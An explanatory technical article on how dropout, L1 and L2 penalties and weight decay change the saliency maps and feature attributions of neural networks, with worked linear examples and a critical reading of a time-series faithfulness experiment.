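# How dropout and L1 and L2 regularisation affect the interpretability of neural networks

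## What are dropout, L1 and L2 penalties, and how is an explanation judged?

Dropout, the L1 penalty and the L2 penalty are standard forms of regularisation. They reduce overfitting, so a neural network learns fewer chance patterns from its training data and predicts better on new cases. Dropout sets randomly chosen units or inputs to zero at each training step. The two penalties add a term to the error that training minimises, and this term grows with the size of the weights, the adjustable numbers that connect one unit to the next. People usually choose among these techniques for accuracy, but the choice also affects which features the trained network relies on, and therefore what an explanation of its predictions shows.

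Most explanations in this field are attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. An attribution displayed over the input, such as the pixels of an image or the steps of a time series, is a saliency map. Two equally accurate networks can give different saliency maps because they were regularised differently. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network on time series with each of the three techniques in turn. On one dataset the accuracies were within about 1% of each other, but the maps differed strongly in how well they identified the time points that the predictions depended on. The averages come from only two random seeds, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, an engineer who chooses a training setting by test accuracy cannot assume that it will also give good explanations.

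### The penalties and weight decay

Training looks for weights θ that make a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, the measure of prediction error, as small as possible. An L1 penalty adds a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds one proportional to the sum of their squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i| \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{L2}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

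The penalty strength λ sets how heavily large weights count. The two formulas look alike but pull on small weights very differently. The derivative of the L1 term has size λ whatever the weight, while the derivative of the L2 term is λθ, which fades as the weight shrinks. A weight of 0.01 therefore gets the same L1 pull as a weight of 1, but an L2 pull a hundred times weaker. This is why an L1 penalty drives many weights to zero and an L2 penalty leaves them small but rarely zero. (Ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot zero by a hair, so anyone counting zeros under an L1 penalty needs a small threshold.)

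Weight decay is a rule about the training step and not a term in the loss. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction δ and applies the usual gradient update with learning rate α:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\theta_t-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty is equivalent to weight decay. The penalty adds λθ to the gradient, so the new weight is $\theta_t-\alpha(\nabla\mathcal{L}+\lambda\theta_t)=(1-\alpha\lambda)\theta_t-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}$, which is weight decay with δ = αλ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) point out in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the best L2 strength therefore depends on the learning rate, which is often overlooked. Halving α also halves the shrinkage per step unless λ is doubled.

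The equivalence fails under Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the L2 penalty sits in the loss, its pull goes through the same division. Take two weights, both equal to 1, with λ = 0.001, and suppose that the first typically has gradients of size 1 and the second of size 0.01. The penalty contributes 0.001 to both gradients, but after the division the pull is about 0.001 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second. Weights with large gradients largely escape the penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for an optimiser that rescales weights unequally, no value of λ makes an L2 penalty match weight decay. Their variant, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division:

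$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,(u_t+\lambda\theta_t)$$

where $u_t$ is Adam's rescaled gradient. On small-image recognition benchmarks, AdamW had a test error 15% lower in relative terms than Adam with an L2 penalty. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also breaks the equivalence, as Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, notes.

A value of λ therefore means little without the optimiser and the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for training large language models with AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.001, that removes one ten-thousandth of each weight per step, the same fraction that plain gradient descent removes with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1. The terms are also used inconsistently. Loshchilov and Hutter complained in 2017 that common software libraries implemented the L2 penalty and called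 it weight decay. Löffler and colleagues trained with Adam and call both L1 and L2 penalties "weight decay". If the L2 term was part of the loss, as their description suggests, their L2 results reflect a penalty that Adam applied unevenly across the weights.

### Dropout in training and afterwards

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout. Each time a training example was presented, the method randomly omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5. The aim was to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several other specific units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described the method in full in *Dropout*. Each random draw leaves a "thinned" network of the remaining units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned versions that share one set of weights, so training with dropout amounts to training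 a vast collection of networks, each very rarely. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the best comparable networks without dropout had an error rate of about 1.60%, compared with 1.35% for a dropout network.

Dropping units lowers the total signal that reaches the next layer, so something has to restore it. The usual method today multiplies the surviving outputs during training. If $y_j$ is the output of unit j and p is the drop rate, the next layer receives

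$$\tilde{y}_j=\frac{r_j\,y_j}{1-p},\qquad r_j=0\text{ with probability }p,\ \text{otherwise }1$$

Dropout doubles the remaining values at a drop rate of 0.5 and increases them by a quarter at 0.2. The average of $\tilde{y}_j$ over many draws is then $y_j$, so the trained network needs no correction. PyTorch, a major deep-learning library, uses this convention in its *Dropout* module. Srivastava and colleagues instead left the remaining values unscaled during training and scaled down the weights at test time. They also used p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their p = 0.8 is a drop rate of 0.2.

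People normally compute saliency maps with dropout switched off. With dropout on, every pass goes through a different thinned network, so the map for one input changes from run to run, and none of the maps describes the network that makes the predictions. The introductory example for Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, puts the model into evaluation mode first. In the PyTorch forum thread *When should we set torch.backends.cudnn.enabled to false, especially for LSTM?*, a user had skipped evaluation mode to get round a software restriction on recurrent networks and obtained different attributions. The reply pointed to dropout and to batch normalisation, which also behaves differently during training.

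Dropout layers normally do nothing while an explanation is computed, so dropout affects the explanation only through the trained weights. As an exception, *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) describes a method that deliberately leaves dropout on, computes many explanations of the same input, and reports their mean and standard deviation. A large standard deviation indicates that the explanation is uncertain.

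### The explanation methods

If f(x) is the network's score for the class of interest, given input x, the simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes as feature i changes. The gradient can miss an important feature where the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Raising the feature from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034.

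Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. This gives each feature's exact contribution in a linear model without an offset, but it still gives 0.034 in the levelled-off example.

Integrated Gradients repairs this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+s(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

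The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so with a baseline of 0 they account for the full 0.993 in the example. But the scores depend on the baseline. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between the features, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. The averaging removes much of the speckle that plain gradient maps show on images. The user must choose the amount of noise.

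Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks and works at a late layer instead of the input. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The user then enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. There are several rules for dividing the shares. For a network of rectifier units without bias terms, one common rule reduces to gradient times input.

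LIME treats the network as a black box. It blanks out parts of the input at random, records the network's outputs and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

Shapley values come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when that feature is added to the input, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate the values from a sample. They also need a rule for what replaces an absent feature.

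These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. An experiment on regularisation therefore has to keep the method, its baseline and its settings fixed while varying the training. Otherwise, a difference between two maps may come from those choices rather than from dropout or λ. All eight methods score inputs. Explaining the units inside a network raises separate difficulties, including polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, and superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

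### Does the map depend on the weights at all?

A regulariser can influence a saliency map only through the trained weights, so a saliency method that barely responds to the weights cannot show the regulariser's effect. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter-randomisation sanity check to test for this problem. It replaces the trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the old. The maps should change substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that suppresses negative signals during the backward pass, failed the test because its maps looked much the same with random weights.

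The evidence on LRP conflicts. Löffler and colleagues found that its maps often stayed similar after randomisation in their time-series networks, whereas Sarpong and Commey list it as passing the check. Both results concern the same division rule, so the disagreement probably comes from the data, the architecture or the implementation, and it is sensible to run the check on the network being explained. Passing proves little by itself, because the purely random maps that Löffler and colleagues included in their comparison also score well, since each random map differs from the next.

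### Five properties of a good explanation

A method that passes the check can still give poor explanations, and "poor" can mean several things.

| Property | Definition | A simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How well an attribution reflects what the model's output actually depends on | Replace the highest-scoring features with average values and record how far the prediction falls |
| Perturbation robustness | How little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly | Correlation between the maps of an input and of a slightly noisy copy |
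| Retraining consistency | How far explanations agree between networks trained separately on the same task | Average rank correlation between the maps that networks with different random seeds give for the same input |
| Ground-truth recovery | How well an attribution picks out features known in advance to determine the label | Share of the top-scoring features that belong to the known set |
| Attribution sparsity | How few input features carry most of the attribution | Smallest fraction of features that holds 90% of the total absolute score |

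The faithfulness measure is a deletion test, which replaces parts of the input and measures how far the prediction falls. The test takes little compute and needs no annotation, but the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the fall hard to interpret.

To measure perturbation robustness, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added noise of between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range to small photographs and correlated the maps from before and after. The noise reduced accuracy only mildly. A common alternative, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the original map and the map for any input within some radius. The choice of measure matters for weight penalties because a penalty that halved every gradient would also halve this distance, without making the pattern of the map any steadier. Correlation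 avoids this problem because it ignores overall scale.

Ground-truth recovery requires data with a planted answer and a check that the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which experimenters insert known shortcut words, verify that the trained model uses them, and then test whether the attribution ranks those words near the top. Without the verification, a low score could mean either that the explanation method failed or that the network learned something else. Human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph, are an even weaker standard because the network may rely on the background.

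Attribution sparsity describes the attribution scores, not the network's weights. An L1 penalty can set most of the weights to zero and still leave the network using every input.

An explanation that does well on one property may do badly on another. For example, a map that is identical for every input is perfectly robust but useless. Löffler and colleagues scored maps on six measures of quality and found the measures essentially uncorrelated.

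Papers use "stability" to mean three different things. Sarpong and Commey mean that the attribution changes little under small changes to the input (perturbation robustness). Löffler and colleagues mean that different examples of the same class get similar maps. Fel and colleagues, whose measure Löffler and colleagues describe, compare models trained on different portions of the data, which is a form of retraining consistency. A finding that a regulariser "improves stability" could refer to any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

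### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An attribution describes the function a network computes but doesn't, on its own, describe the process that produced the data. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods yield associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting these associations as causal requires assumptions that researchers seldom state and that hold even less often.

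Regularisation makes it important to distinguish what a network uses from what is true of the world. Suppose two thermometers in one room always show the same reading, and a network uses their readings to predict whether the heating is on. One training run might produce a network that uses only the first thermometer, and another might produce one that uses both equally. A faithful attribution gives the second thermometer no credit in the first network and half the credit in the other. Both attributions are correct, but neither shows whether the second thermometer measures the room's temperature.

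## How do the penalties change what a network relies on?

The two-thermometer example can be simplified and solved by hand. Suppose a linear model has to predict a target equal to $2x_1$ from two inputs, $x_1$ and an exact copy $x_2=x_1$, each with a mean square of 1. The model's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so its mean squared error is $(2-w_1-w_2)^2$. This error is zero for any two weights that add up to 2. The regulariser can therefore determine whether the model uses $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, because the data fit all three cases equally well.

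### Two copies of one input

With an L2 penalty and λ = 0.5, training minimises

$$(2-w_1-w_2)^2+0.5\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

(This version omits the conventional factor of ½. With that factor, λ = 1 gives the same result.) The minimum is at $w_1=w_2=0.8$. The weights are equal because, for a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the total is split evenly. For a total of 1.6, weights of 0.8 and 0.8 give a sum of squares of 1.28, while 1.6 and 0 give 2.56.

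An L1 penalty replaces the last term with $0.5\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. As long as neither weight is negative, both terms depend only on the sum of the weights, and the best sum is 1.75. The pairs (1.75, 0), (0.875, 0.875) and (0.3, 1.45) are therefore equally good. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves more generally that, for almost every set of target values, linear regression with an L1 penalty has more than one solution if the inputs that tie for the strongest correlation with the remaining error are linearly dependent.

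The training algorithm then determines how the weight is divided between the two copies. Plain gradient descent applies the same update to both weights as long as both are positive, so the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.975 and 0.775. A solver that starts from zero and optimises one weight at a time puts the full 1.75 on whichever input it updates first. Although the L1 penalty is known for selecting a few inputs, it does not do this among exact copies under gradient descent.

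In a linear model, the gradient with respect to each input is that input's weight, so these weights are also the saliency map. The L2 map always shows two equally important inputs, while the L1 map may show one important input, two equal ones or anything in between, even though the predictions are identical in every case.

Now let the second input be a slightly smaller copy, $x_2=0.9x_1$. L1 puts the full weight of 1.75 on $x_1$, because the same contribution through $x_2$ would need a weight 11% larger and so incur a larger penalty. L2 puts about 0.87 on $x_1$ and 0.78 on $x_2$. The L1 map gives $x_2$ no credit, even though $x_2$ carries exactly the same information as $x_1$. If the copy were larger, $x_2=1.1x_1$, L1 would instead put a weight of 1.61 on $x_2$ and none on $x_1$. A change of units can therefore move the entire L1 map from one input to the other. Rescaling all inputs to the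 same mean square before training prevents this, but it also brings back the tie.

Real inputs are more often imperfectly correlated than identical. If both inputs have mean square 1 and a correlation of 0.9, L1 again puts 1.75 on $x_1$ and nothing on $x_2$, this time because $x_1$ is the better predictor. L2 puts 0.96 on $x_1$ and 0.63 on $x_2$. The L2 map correctly shows that the model uses $x_2$, although the target does not depend on it.

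In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed combining the two penalties and reported a grouping effect, in which strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. In the exact-copy example, applying both penalties at 0.5 gives weights of 0.7 and 0.7. Even a small L2 term breaks the L1 tie in favour of equal weights.

### Dropout as an L2 penalty that adapts to the data

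Dropout applied to the inputs also splits the credit evenly, and in a linear model the reason is exact. With the usual rescaling, each input $x_j$ becomes $\tilde x_j=r_jx_j/(1-p)$, which still averages $x_j$. Its variance is $x_j^2\,p/(1-p)$, because the random 0 or 1, $r_j$, has variance p(1 − p) and the rescaling divides that by (1 − p)². The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. The masks are independent, so the variances add:

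$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\sum_j w_j\tilde x_j\big)^2\Big]=\big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Averaged over the data, the last term is an L2 penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by p/(1 − p) and by the mean square of its input. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derived this equivalence as part of a wider analysis of regression models. With a drop rate of p = 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1 and the exact copies each get a weight of 0.67. With a drop rate of one third, the factor is 0.5 and each copy gets 0.8, the same as in the earlier L2 result.

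The dependence on the mean square matters when the inputs have different scales. The table compares the solutions, and its last column gives the gradient-times-input attribution, which is each weight multiplied by its input when $x_1=1$.

| Training | Weights, exact copy | Weights, $x_2=0.9x_1$ | Gradient times input, $x_2=0.9x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.5 | any split of 1.75 | 1.75 and 0 | 1.75 and 0 |
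| L2, λ = 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.87 and 0.78 | 0.87 and 0.70 |
| Input dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

When a network receives two copies of the same input at different scales, dropout leads it to give the smaller copy a larger weight that exactly offsets the difference in scale. Gradient times input then gives the two copies equal credit whatever their units, while the plain gradient ranks the smaller copy first. With L2, both methods rank the larger copy first.

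For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, the penalty also depends on how confident the model is. If $q_i$ is the predicted probability for example i, Wager and colleagues' approximation of the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i,j}q_i(1-q_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

The factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one that is 99% certain. Dropout therefore penalises a feature's weight only in examples where the feature is present, and very little when the prediction is confident. A word that occurs in few documents but nearly always determines the class can keep a large weight, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty shrinks that weight however rarely the word occurs.

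Wager and colleagues compared dropout with L2 in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. They scaled the features so that differences in size could not explain the result. After training on 75 examples, the model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active informative feature, compared with 66% for the model trained with L2. Over all test cases the gap was smaller, at 55% to 53%. It is reasonable to expect that attributions for a text classifier would give more credit to rare, informative words if it were trained with input dropout instead of L2, but the simulation measured only accuracy, not attributions.

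The equivalence only partly carries over to deep networks. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) distinguished two ways dropout regularises these networks. It changes the average objective, as in the derivation above, and the randomness of its individual updates has a further regularising effect, much like the noise from training on small batches.

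### Dropout and interactions between inputs

Unlike a linear model, a network can also make the effect of one input depend on another. The simplest such interaction is a product of inputs, which becomes zero if dropout removes any one of them. With dropout rate p, a product of k inputs therefore survives with probability $(1-p)^k$. At p = 0.5, a single input survives half the time, a product of two a quarter of the time and a product of four one time in sixteen.

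Rescaling the surviving inputs restores the product's average but makes the product noisier. The penalty factor is p/(1 − p) for a single input and $(1-p)^{-k}-1$ for a product of k inputs. At p = 0.5, this is 1 for one input, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. If a product has mean square 1 and a true coefficient of 2, and the model has no other way to fit the target, the learned coefficient is $2(1-p)^k$. At p = 0.5, this is 1 for a single input and 0.125 for a product of four.

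Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) developed this into a general account of dropout in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They define an interaction of order k as the part of a function that needs k variables together and that no smaller group of them can explain. The number of possible interactions rises steeply with the order, and 25 inputs give 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 groups of four. A flexible network therefore has far more ways to fit noise with complicated interactions than with simple effects. Dropout counteracts this by multiplying the average training update for an interaction by the same factor $(1-p)^k$.

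In their main experiment, they generated 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and an unrelated random target, so that everything a network learned was spurious. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, then fitted decision trees of increasing depth to each network's outputs to estimate how much of the variation came from single inputs, pairs and triples. Dropout on inputs and on hidden units both reduced the total spurious structure, and they reduced high-order interactions the most. With 128 units per layer, input dropout remained just as effective, but dropout on hidden units had only a small effect. The placement of dropout matters because dropout on hidden units acts against interactions among those units, each of which may already combine many inputs.

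Weight decay had a much weaker effect than dropout on the same data. Strong decay reduced interactions modestly, but above a strength of 0.2 the networks gave the same output for every input. Lengerich and colleagues found no usable setting that matched dropout. Early stopping did not single out interactions either, but it worked well with dropout because networks tend to learn simple effects first, and dropout further delays learning the complicated ones.

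This pressure against interactions is harmful when the interactions are real. In data on demand for shared bicycles in New York, the hour and the day interact, and the best drop rate was 0. Lengerich and colleagues also added an artificial class to a collection of newsgroup texts. An example belonged to this class only if k extra features were all above 0.5, and they report best drop rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k = 1, 2 and 3. This trend is weak evidence because, for k = 3, every rate from 0 to 0.5 gave an accuracy between 0.39 and 0.41, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 over five runs.

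Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. They define the interaction between two variables as the change in one variable's Shapley value when the other is present instead of masked. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5. Dropout weakened the interactions between the hidden units feeding the dropout layer, but this does not show that pixels interact less. Their proof that dropout weakens interactions assumes that most components of an interaction have the same sign.

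Zhang and colleagues also gave 5% of the training examples random labels and trained networks until they memorised those examples. The memorised examples had stronger interactions than ordinary ones on all three datasets. The strength was almost double on photographs of faces, 0.0117 against 0.0065, but only about 12% higher on a set of varied small images. This fits the idea that networks memorise an unusual example through a particular combination of features.

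The link between dropout and interactions also affects methods that leave dropout on after training to measure uncertainty. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of k independent yes-or-no variables, with enough data for every network to learn its task confidently. When they switched dropout on for prediction, the predictions for k = 1 barely changed, but those for k = 4 became uncertain. Retraining on resampled data, another way to estimate uncertainty, showed no such difference. A large spread across dropout passes may therefore mean only that the prediction depends on several variables together. The same caution should apply to methods that report the standard deviation of many explanations computed with dropout on, although this experiment tested only predictions.

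### Why weaker interactions should help per-feature scores

Readers naturally add up the scores in an attribution, which works if the inputs contribute separately. For $f=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ at the point (1, 1), scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly predict how much the output falls when $x_1$, $x_2$ or both are set to zero. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the same point, setting $x_1$, $x_2$ or both to zero lowers the output by 1. Only scores of 1 and 1 match the effect of zeroing each input alone, but they wrongly predict a fall of 2 when both are zeroed. The absolute errors over these three cases add up to at least 1 for any choice of scores.

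You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved lower bounds of this kind for larger products and sums of products. In their calculations, the smallest achievable total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features, partly because the number of subsets of features doubles with every added feature. They proved that scores for suitable *groups* of features can bring the error to zero. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, also warn that explanation methods applied after training can mislead when a model is too complex, especially in its feature interactions.

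If dropout weakens interactions, and single scores miss less when interactions are weaker, then dropout should make per-feature attributions a better summary of the network. This is an inference, because Lengerich and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured interactions but did not test whether attributions improved, and You and colleagues did not vary dropout. The inference is stronger for input dropout than for dropout in late layers, which can leave interactions among the inputs intact. Where the real process contains interactions, as in the bicycle data, a high drop rate may make the network easier to summarise but a worse model of that process.

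### Weight decay in networks with normalisation layers

In the linear example, smaller weights meant a different function. That is often untrue in modern networks, because most contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation takes the weighted sum Xw that enters a unit, subtracts its mean μ over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned gain γ and offset β before the nonlinearity g:

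$$y=g\left(\frac{Xw-\mu(Xw)}{\sigma(Xw)}\,\gamma+\beta\right)$$

Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the function stays the same, as does every saliency map that depends only on the function. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on such weights does not make the function simpler. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights together.

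Suppose the two copied inputs fed a unit like this, with weights of 1.6 and 0.2. Weight decay would shrink both weights by the same percentage, so their ratio would stay at eight to one, as would the ratio of their scores in the saliency map. Decay alone would therefore no longer even out the credit. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) states more generally that when the scale of the weights has no effect at all, decay changes their overall length but does not directly change their direction. An L1 penalty takes the same amount off each weight, so it can still change which inputs the unit uses. For example, subtracting 0.1 from both weights would leave 1.5 and 0.1, a ratio of fifteen to one.

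The length of the weights affects how fast their direction changes during training. Halving their length doubles the gradient and also doubles how far a step of a given size turns them. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the *effective learning rate*, or the rate at which the direction changes, is therefore $\alpha/\lVert w\rVert^2$. For Adam it is $\alpha/\lVert w\rVert$, because Adam corrects for the size of the gradient. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high by keeping the weights short. Without it, the weights tend to grow and learning slows down.

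Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Test error stayed roughly constant across combinations of α and λ that gave the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at very large values. However, decay still acts directly on layers without normalisation and on the gains just before the output. With layer normalisation, which normalises across the units of a layer, the output stays the same only if the layer's whole weight matrix is scaled by a single factor. The argument that small weights make explanations steadier by limiting input curvature applies only to networks where the size of the weights affects the function.

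A change in learning rate can still alter what a network learns. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) compared training runs of ResNet-18, a standard image network, that ended with the same training loss and weight length. Test error differed with the learning rate used earlier in training, so short weights alone did not explain the benefit of decay. The researchers propose that decay combined with a high learning rate stops the training loss from falling to zero. The updates therefore stay noisy, and the noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. In their experiments this sensitivity fell steadily as the product αλ rose, and test error on one dataset was lowest when αλ was about 0.005. The theoretical part is a conjecture, and the sensitivity measured here is to the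 weights, whereas gradient saliency maps show sensitivity to the inputs.

Language models usually see each training text about once, so weight decay has little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and found almost no gap between training and test loss even without decay. Decay lowered the final training loss, but a run without it followed the same loss curve once they adjusted the learning rate to match the effective learning rate of the run with decay. This worked only at full numerical precision. In bfloat16, the lower-precision format common in large-scale training, the adjusted run diverged, so decay also helped stabilise training there. However, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that stronger decay led to more frequent loss spikes in transformers with five different normalisation designs.

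*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the matching result more precisely. Adjusting only the learning rate of a run without weight decay brought its loss curve to within 0.0048, on average, of the curve for a run with λ = 0.1. That gap is smaller than the differences of 0.011 to 0.016 produced by changing only the random seed in the paper's 124-million-parameter reference model. Across models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, runs with the same effective learning rate had nearly the same loss throughout training, even when their learning rates and weight lengths differed widely. The simple theory does not guarantee this match, because transformers are not exactly scale-invariant in their weights, and removing some of the normalisation made the match worse.

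Two networks with matching loss curves may rely on different features. Löffler and colleagues' time-series networks had similar accuracies but very different saliency maps. Neither D'Angelo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared attributions between their matched runs. If saliency maps change when λ rises in a normalised network, the cause may be the higher effective learning rate rather than a preference for small weights. To separate the two, an experimenter would need another run with a lower λ and a learning rate adjusted to match.

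## Are saliency maps of regularised networks more faithful?

The most direct evidence comes from the time-series experiment by Löffler and colleagues. Faithfulness scores differed widely between the regularisers, but the best regulariser depended on how the researchers removed parts of the input. Removal tests have another weakness when used to compare networks, because the result depends on the network as well as the map. Regularisation changes faithfulness scores, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes maps more faithful in general.

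### The experiment

The network had four blocks, each with a convolution of 16 or 32 filters, batch normalisation and a rectifier. Löffler and colleagues trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.002 on three public datasets. FordA and FordB contain recordings of engine noise, and the task is to detect a fault. NATOPS contains readings from body sensors worn by people making aircraft-handling signals, so each example has many channels instead of one. The architecture was about 89% accurate on FordA, 75% on FordB and 96% on NATOPS.

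They varied the three regularisers separately, starting from no regularisation. The largest penalty strengths they discuss are 0.05 for L1 and 0.03 for L2. They computed saliency maps with nine methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. To compare the regularisers, they pooled the scores of all nine methods.

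### Two ways of removing time points

Both faithfulness scores are based on the probability that the network still gives to the class after part of a time series is replaced with average values from the data. Replacing that part with zeros would be more likely to produce a series unlike any real one.

Temporal Importance (TI) replaces the highest-ranked points one after another, wherever they lie, until 20% of the input values have gone. Temporal Sequence (TS) finds the highest-ranked point and replaces a connected stretch around it. If $m_c(X)$ is the probability of class c for series X, the scores for one series are

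$$\text{TI}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}m_c(X'_l)\qquad\qquad\text{TS}=m_c(X)-m_c(X')$$

Here $X'_l$ is the series after l replacements, L is the number of steps, and X′ is the series without the stretch. Higher is better for both. TI as defined here can't be positive, so the positive values in the study must be on a rescaled axis.

Suppose a network gives a class a probability of 0.9, and two time points each contribute 0.3 of this. A perfect map ranks these two points first. As TI removes them, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3. The average is 0.6 whether the points are neighbours or far apart. TS gives a fall of 0.6 if one stretch covers both points, but only 0.3 if they are far apart. TS therefore favours networks that rely on clustered points, even when the maps are equally good.

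TI has a different bias, because it averages the remaining probability rather than the drop from the starting probability. If one network's probability goes from 0.98 to 0.74 to 0.50 and another's from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.50, the averages are 0.74 and 0.60. The second network gets the better TI score although its probability fell less than half as far. A regulariser that makes a network less confident could therefore improve the TI score without improving the maps. L1 and L2 penalties can reduce confidence, since shrinking the last layer's weights brings the class scores closer together.

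### What the researchers expected and found

Löffler and colleagues expected dropout to make a network rely less on individual features. They thought this would improve the score on TI, which can pick out points anywhere, and worsen the score on TS. They expected L1 to leave fewer, more important features and so raise TS, and L2 to even out the importance of features and so make the two scores similar.

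| Regulariser | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Higher TI, lower TS | With a small drop rate, better TI than L1 or L2 on all three datasets; a rate of 0.2 stood out with markedly better faithfulness scores |
| L1 | Higher TS | Higher TS on all three datasets; no meaningful score on FordA at λ = 0.05 |
| L2 | Similar TI and TS | Higher TS on FordA and FordB |

Stronger regularisation tended to lower TI and raise TS. Support for the researchers' hypotheses is mixed, although they consider them confirmed. The L1 result matched their prediction. For L2, they predicted that neither score would stand out, but TS rose on two datasets.

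The argument about dropout explains why one network might do better on TI than on TS, but not why a dropout network should do better on TI than an L1 network. If dropout spreads reliance over more points, each removal should take away less of the prediction, and TI should get worse. Removing 20% of the input could eliminate a prediction that depends equally on 20 points out of 100, but only a fifth of one that depends equally on all 100. The advantage of small drop rates must therefore have some other cause, such as a difference in confidence, in accuracy or in how the networks respond to altered inputs.

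The result at a drop rate of 0.2 is hard to interpret. Löffler and colleagues describe it as an outlier, and with only two seeds, one unusual training run can change the average a lot. Researchers would need to test this rate with many more seeds before recommending it for better explanations.

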